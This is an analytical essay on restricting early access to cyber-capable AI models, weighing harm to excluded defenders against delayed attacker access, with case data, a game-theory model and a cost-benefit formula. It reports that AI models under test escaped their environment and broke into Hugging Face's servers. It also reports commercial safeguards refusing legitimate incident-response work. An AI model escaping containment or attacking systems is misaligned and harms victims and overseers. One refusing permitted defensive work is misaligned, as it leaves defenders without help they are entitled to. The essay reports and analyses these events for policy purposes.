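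The mass break-ins that many people feared had not happened by late October. Germany's cybersecurity agency had expected attackers to move much faster and found the flaws harder to exploit than it had thought. A team at the security start-up Tolmo did build a working exploit in less than a day. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, one laboratory's decoys had received more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses by 26 October. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 takeovers of his own unpatched decoys, which he had made easy to exploit. The security firm Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement linking a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell.

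Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded that a wave of website hacks had largely been averted. It is less clear how much early access contributed, because the patches, the shutdowns and the difficulty of the exploit all helped. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. But the head of Trail of Bits, another security firm that had audited PHP, said his company had an unpublished exploit that worked reliably on ordinary servers and gave full control of the machine. If a criminal group had built it before a patch existed, the damage could have been enormous. Closing these two flaws was clearly worthwhile, even though PHP and the websites that use it still had others.

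Owners of old systems gained much less, because the release publicized an obscure flaw without fixing it for them. The patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later, and Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

The October patches also didn't close every route to the same kind of attack. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 26 October a further flaw that could let attackers run code, for which PHP planned no emergency patch. phpAfterShell followed a month later and, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026), reopened the original route. To use it, an attacker has to control the data a website is saving about a visit and have something interrupt the save partway through, and attackers could not count on finding those conditions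 at every website.

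## What defenders lose while broad release is delayed

PHP's developers and auditors could determine how dangerous their memory problem was partly because Anthropic and OpenAI had let them use restricted models. Maintainers not chosen by either company had to use weaker models or wait. The case for giving selected defenders access first holds only if this waiting does less harm than the early repairs prevent.

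### Organisations that can't scan their own code

The R Street Institute, a free-market US think tank, objects that tiered access has kept the best models from "those defenders not lucky enough to be selected" without keeping capable ones from attackers. In its example, a bank has the advantage over an attacker with the same AI system because the bank can run the system on its own source code and fix flaws permanently, whereas the attacker usually has to probe from outside.

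This argument works well for code that the bank writes itself. But a bank also buys a lot of software that it can't read or repair, and for that software it gains more if the supplier has the model. So the organisations that write software but aren't on the list lose most directly, such as a regional bank with its own payment app or a small company that makes booking software for clinics. A water utility that writes no code loses much less.

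*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* gives some idea of how many flaws organisations without early access missed. It compares Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. Before the launch, a Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month. With access, it disclosed about 36 more a month than it would have if its disclosures had grown at the Chinese firms' rate. Flaws that firms credited to their own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32.

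Chinese firms differ from American ones in other ways, so the study also looked at 26 large firms from elsewhere, including security vendors, chip makers and banks. Up to the end of May, before any of them could have joined through the programme's expansion, Glasswing firms' disclosures grew about 40 per cent more than theirs, or roughly 12 flaws a month. That estimate is less certain and covers only the first two months of access, when the effect was still building. A large software maker left off the list may therefore have missed one to three dozen flaws a month. The clinics' supplier would have missed far fewer because it has much less code.

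Excluded firms found fewer flaws, but the flaws they missed do harm only if attackers find them, and there is no evidence yet that these firms suffered more break-ins. The number of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited didn't change relative to the 26 other firms. The data could rule out a doubling but not a moderate change, and attackers had probably prepared most of that period's secret attacks before the launch.

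The exclusion is permanent for Chinese and Russian firms, and it harms other people too. Most of the exploited flaws in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, which attackers link into large networks of infected devices. A family in another country may own one of those routers, and the network may attack a hospital that has never bought a Chinese product.

Excluded software makers got some unexpected help from independent researchers who look for flaws in return for rewards. These researchers now had to compete with Glasswing firms' own AI searches, and some of their effort seems to have moved to software that the restricted model hadn't reached. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. The numbers per researcher are small, and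 part of the decline may have begun earlier.

### Rich and poor organisations

Jaya Baloo is chief operating officer and head of security at AISLE, which sells help finding and fixing flaws and would benefit from wider access to models. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she accepts that restrictions can slow the spread of dangerous skills. A capable model packs years of experience into a tool anyone can use, so she worries less about elite spies than about the many people who previously couldn't carry out a sophisticated attack.

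But she thinks restrictions hurt defenders more. Large companies and well-funded agencies can hire people to make up for a missing tool. A small company or local authority can't, and AI could partly replace the specialists it lacks. Restricting AI therefore widens the gap between organisations that can defend themselves and those that can't. This affects everyone, because small teams maintain much of the software that everyone else uses.

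Baloo offers no measurements, and her argument doesn't fit every poor organisation. The hospital whose only technician can't alter the scanner's software would gain little from a stronger model. Her argument fits organisations in the middle much better, such as a company with two programmers who can fix their own code but have never had time to search it for vulnerabilities.

She also compares the restrictions to the 1990s export controls on encryption, which she says mainly delayed defenders. That comparison is weaker than it looks because strong encryption mostly protects whoever has it. Criminals can use it to hide their messages, or to lock files after breaking into a network, but it doesn't help them break in. A model that builds exploits does help them break in, so delaying its release can also prevent attacks.

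### Learning to use the model later

Security teams need time to learn how to direct a new model, when to distrust it and how to fit it into their work. Suppose a team needs four months of practice. If it gets the model six months before attackers do, it will have been proficient for two months by the time they get it. If both get the model on the same day, the team will still be learning during the first four months of attacks. A developer who counted only the attacks during the restricted months would miss much of this harm, because it comes after the restriction ends.

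*The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The safeguards on the commercial models the team tried blocked the work because the log contained attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the job in hours rather than the usual days.

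Ondrejka works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and he discloses that the company has a commercial interest in the access rules. He argues that when rules keep the best tools from defenders, "the hard-won lessons migrate onto somebody else's technology". Hugging Face has presumably learned a lot about using GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, and may well start with it next time.

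The case is less clear as evidence against restricting a model like Mythos. Filters on public models stopped the team, and a developer can relax those for a vetted user without releasing anything new. The team also found a substitute quickly. A team can learn much of what it needs, such as how to check reports and test patches, on a weaker model, while a broad release would give attackers practice too. Ondrejka proposes measuring how long an authorised defender waits for the best tool and how often models refuse approved work. Those figures would do more to settle the learning argument than further examples.

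### Checking the developer's claims

While only selected users have a model, the developer is the main source of evidence about it. This is a problem for anyone who has to act on the developer's claims, such as a government drafting rules or a company deciding whether to pay for an emergency security review. The dispute over whether Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models has been hard to settle partly because sceptics couldn't run it on code they chose.

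A developer can make its claims easier to check without a broad release by giving independent testers access. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested the strongest models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a US government test of building exploits. The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 40.7 and 38.1, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. A handful of testers can produce such figures, so the difficulty of checking claims is a poor reason for broad release.

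### Companies that build defensive tools

Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and Axios reports that they now compete on access to models too. Organisations spent the two months after Glasswing's launch lobbying Anthropic for access. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, three of the first partners, can build products on the model, but a start-up without access can't. The start-up's customers lose out too, and many may be small organisations that buy security as a service because they have no security staff.

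R Street argues that this rewards companies for spending on lawyers and lobbyists instead of research. Much of its criticism targets officials who pick winners, although a private company's choice of customers is also a market decision. But its point that large, well-known firms tend to get access first applies whether officials or companies choose, and it is true of Glasswing's first members. The developers also make money from selective access, as Axios notes, so they may not choose recipients for public benefit alone.

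The evidence for this loss is mostly that vendors scrambled to get access, which suggests they thought it was valuable. It is very hard to count the products that were not built because access was delayed.

Companies that do get access become dependent on it. When the US export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 in June, vetted defenders lost access too. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported about two weeks later that Anthropic was restoring access for selected organisations. A security product that relied on the model would have been without it throughout that period.

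### The older argument for full disclosure

Security researchers had a similar dispute about individual flaws. In the 1990s, many thought it was useless to report flaws privately because companies ignored the reports, so they published the details immediately on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, argued that it warned customers and made a flaw more expensive for the company to ignore than to fix. The same reasoning supports releasing a flaw-finding model to everyone, because software makers would know that anybody could find their flaws and would have to fix them.

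Openness probably does speed up repair, but faster repair isn't always a benefit. In the earlier example, the water utility could wait a month to patch at an expected cost of $20,000, until a better model for attackers made it worth paying $25,000 to patch at once. The utility then patches sooner but is $5,000 worse off, because it is paying to avoid a danger that the release created.

The argument is much stronger when the company that should fix a flaw doesn't suffer the harm it causes. Suppose a router maker saves $1 million by ignoring a flaw that will cost its customers $5 million. If publicity forces it to spend the $1 million, people are better off overall as long as attacks cost customers less than $4 million before they install the patch. Early access to a model wouldn't help, because the maker already knew about the flaw and didn't want to fix it.

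Coordinated disclosure kept companies under pressure from eventual publication but gave them time to respond. When an AI developer first restricts a model, it could similarly announce the date it intends to widen access. Software makers would then know how long they had, while attackers would still have to wait. Anthropic gave no such date in April. In June it was planning a formal programme to decide who could use Mythos 5, but Axios reported that it had no timeline for that either.

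### How much of the loss others make up

A clinic may use booking software that no Glasswing member has ever examined. Supporters of restriction reply that the clinic still gets patches from the makers of its operating system and browser, but those patches don't fix flaws in the booking software.

Defenders without early access can also use weaker models. R Street itself reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, scored 66.6 per cent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing real flaws, while Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent. R Street also cites AISLE's experiment with eight open models, all of which detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One was a small model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text).

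R Street uses these results to argue that attackers already have what they need. It can't rely fully on both this argument and the claim that delay does defenders serious harm, because defenders can run the same cheap models. If those models match Mythos at finding flaws, defenders lose little by not having it. If Mythos is much better, they lose a lot, but keeping it from attackers is also much more valuable.

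Both are partly true, though, because attackers can choose their tools more freely than defenders can. A government agency may not be allowed to run a Chinese model, and Anthropic said in October that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Defenders whom a developer has not yet vetted therefore get less from public models than the test scores suggest. A criminal, meanwhile, can download an open-weight model with hardly any safeguards.

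The final reply is that exclusion can be brief. Anthropic widened access in steps, and a software company that wanted only to scan its own code waited about four and a half months after Glasswing's launch for access. That delay is a real loss, but a much smaller one than a permanent restriction would cause.

### OpenAI's controlled acceleration

In April OpenAI proposed a different design, "controlled acceleration", which would quickly give many trusted defenders access. It rejected both unrestricted release and confining the best models to a few selected organisations. Access would come in tiers based on who the defenders are, what they need the model for and how many people their work protects. Someone who wants to secure their own code could join the lowest tier. A more powerful or permissive model would require stricter vetting, more monitoring and firmer commitments on security.

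Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. The table compares verified access with release to a small group, like the first one in Glasswing.

| | Small cohort | Controlled acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | A few dozen organisations whose software many people use | Thousands of people and organisations, in tiers |
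| Main protection against misuse | Hardly anyone has the model | Vetting, monitoring and the power to withdraw access |
| How small organisations benefit | Their suppliers' patches | Patches, their own access, and help from security contractors |
| Main weakness | Nobody searches the code that members don't examine | Attackers have many more accounts to steal |

The risk of theft rises with the number of organisations that have access. If each organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of having its access stolen in a given month, the chance of at least one theft that month is about 5 per cent with 50 organisations and over 99 per cent with 5,000. Controlled acceleration therefore has to make each theft brief and limit what the thief can do, because it can't depend on preventing every one. OpenAI's plan allows it to block more requests, cut a user's allowance, make them verify their identity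 again, move them to a lower tier or remove them altogether. These measures work only if OpenAI notices the misuse, which is hard when an attacker's requests look like a defender's.

OpenAI accepts that many small hospitals and water utilities couldn't operate such a model themselves, and wants to reach them through security contractors and similar organisations. As TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out, this makes the contractors a more important source of risk. They often manage clients' computers remotely, using software that attackers already abuse. Such abuse made up 26 per cent of detections in one security firm's data. Someone who broke into a contractor might get both the model and a way into every client's computers.

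The two designs soon became more alike. OpenAI at first kept its most permissive models for a small group, while Anthropic introduced tiers. Tiered access seems better for finding flaws, since many defenders can use that ability and public models already have much of it. Limiting access to a small cohort is easier to justify for building exploits, where Mythos Preview had a clearer lead and fewer defenders need the tool.

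### A model of unequal access to AI defence

Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*, used evolutionary game theory to study what happens when some defenders have much better tools than others. In this kind of model, people don't calculate the best strategy but tend to copy others who are doing better. Attackers choose whether to attack, and defenders choose between strong, expensive AI protection and cheap, basic protection. When an attack occurs, a defender's payoff is:

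*pB* − *C* − (1 − *p*)*W*

A defender's payoff depends on the chance that the defence works (*p*), the benefit of staying secure (*B*), the cost of the defence (*C*) and the loss if it fails (*W*). In the main example, strong protection works 82 per cent of the time and costs 0.41, while basic protection works 75 per cent of the time and costs 0.20. The payoff is 0.165 for strong protection and 0.188 for basic, so defenders shift towards basic protection. Attacks continue because attacking these defenders is profitable.

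Bashir and colleagues then added a few committed defenders, such as government agencies, who always use strong protection and whom others may copy. In another version, a subsidy paid these defenders' costs. The team ran 10,000 games, each with 100 defenders and randomly chosen values. The table's last column shows the long-run chance that an attack takes place and succeeds.

| Committed defenders | Strong protection | Successful attacks |
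|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 13.4% |
| 6, without subsidy | 80.6% | 10.8% |
| 6, with subsidy | 99.8% | 8.8% |
| All 100, without subsidy | 100% | 9.1% |

Subsidising six defenders cut successful attacks by about a third, roughly as much as committing everyone to strong protection. Bashir and colleagues conclude that supporting a small, trusted group can make the whole population safer, and see this as a theoretical basis for differential access.

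That conclusion depends heavily on how the model treats copying. The subsidy raises the average payoff that others see from strong protection, but a defender who copies the subsidised group still pays the full cost, which a real hospital would probably notice. The small number of subsidies needed in the main example also depends on the chosen values. Six subsidies add 0.025 to the visible payoff, just enough to cover the 0.022 gap between strong and basic protection. If strong protection cost 0.51 instead of 0.41, the same formula would require 24 subsidies.

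The model also omits the cost of the subsidy. With ten committed defenders, the subsidy raises defenders' average welfare from 0.274 to 0.315. This 0.041 gain equals the subsidy divided among all 100 defenders, so whoever pays for it loses as much as the defenders gain.

Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers in their model are all alike and don't adapt. Every attacker is also equally likely to meet every defender, whereas real organisations are connected only to some others. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) studies a similar contest in which the structure of these connections matters.

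The model's most important limit for the question of delay is that defenders in it are held back by price rather than by a release date. Any defender who sees strong protection working can buy it the next day. In a restricted programme, a hospital that sees a Glasswing member doing well can't follow its example, so a small group can't spread good practice as it does in the model. The results therefore support subsidising tools that everyone may use, as in the promote-access approach of *Asymmetry by Design*, more than they support withholding an AI model from most defenders.

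### When another month is worth its cost

Baloo suggests asking whether a tool's total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage it gives attackers. She cites the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the US government weighs whether to disclose a flaw it has found or keep it for its own use. A developer that has already restricted a model faces a narrower question, which is whether to go on restricting it. One more month is justified only if the fixes it adds prevent more harm than excluded defenders suffer by waiting. In symbols, the developer should continue while:

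*F* × *h* × *s* > *C*

*F* is the number of fixes that users install during the month, and *h* is the average harm each fix prevents by being installed before attackers get the model. *s* is the chance that attackers have no equally good model from another source that month. If they have one, the restriction doesn't limit them. *C* is the harm to excluded defenders from another month without the model.

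Suppose, using invented numbers, that *h* is $40,000 and that 2,000 excluded organisations each lose an average of $3,000 a month, so *C* is $6 million. The number of fixes falls each month as defenders finish the easy repairs and maintainers fall behind, and *s* falls as rivals catch up.

| Month | Fixes | Chance attackers have no equal model | Harm prevented | Harm to excluded defenders | Net benefit |
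|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 95% | $15.2m | $6m | $9.2m |
| 2 | 340 | 90% | $12.2m | $6m | $6.2m |
| 3 | 280 | 85% | $9.5m | $6m | $3.5m |
| 4 | 220 | 80% | $7.0m | $6m | $1.0m |
| 5 | 160 | 75% | $4.8m | $6m | −$1.2m |
| 6 | 100 | 70% | $2.8m | $6m | −$3.2m |

A restricted programme can be beneficial overall and still go on too long. Here, the programme starts doing more harm than good in the fifth month. A developer that looked only at the total might miss this, because the net benefit after six months is still $15.6 million. It would have been $20 million if the developer had stopped after four months.

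Lost practice could justify ending the delay sooner. If each month of delay also leaves excluded teams less practised, and this causes another $1.5 million of harm later, *C* rises to $7.5 million and the fourth month of delay is no longer worthwhile.

Widening access could prolong the delay for organisations that remain excluded. Suppose the developer admits half of the excluded organisations at the start of the fifth month, so *C* falls from $6 million to $3 million. The extra accounts give attackers more chances to steal access, which lowers *s* from 75 to 65 per cent. Fixes made that month would prevent about $4.2 million of harm, so it is worth keeping the other half out a little longer. In the sixth month, with *s* at 60 per cent, fixes would prevent only $2.4 million, and the developer should let the rest in.
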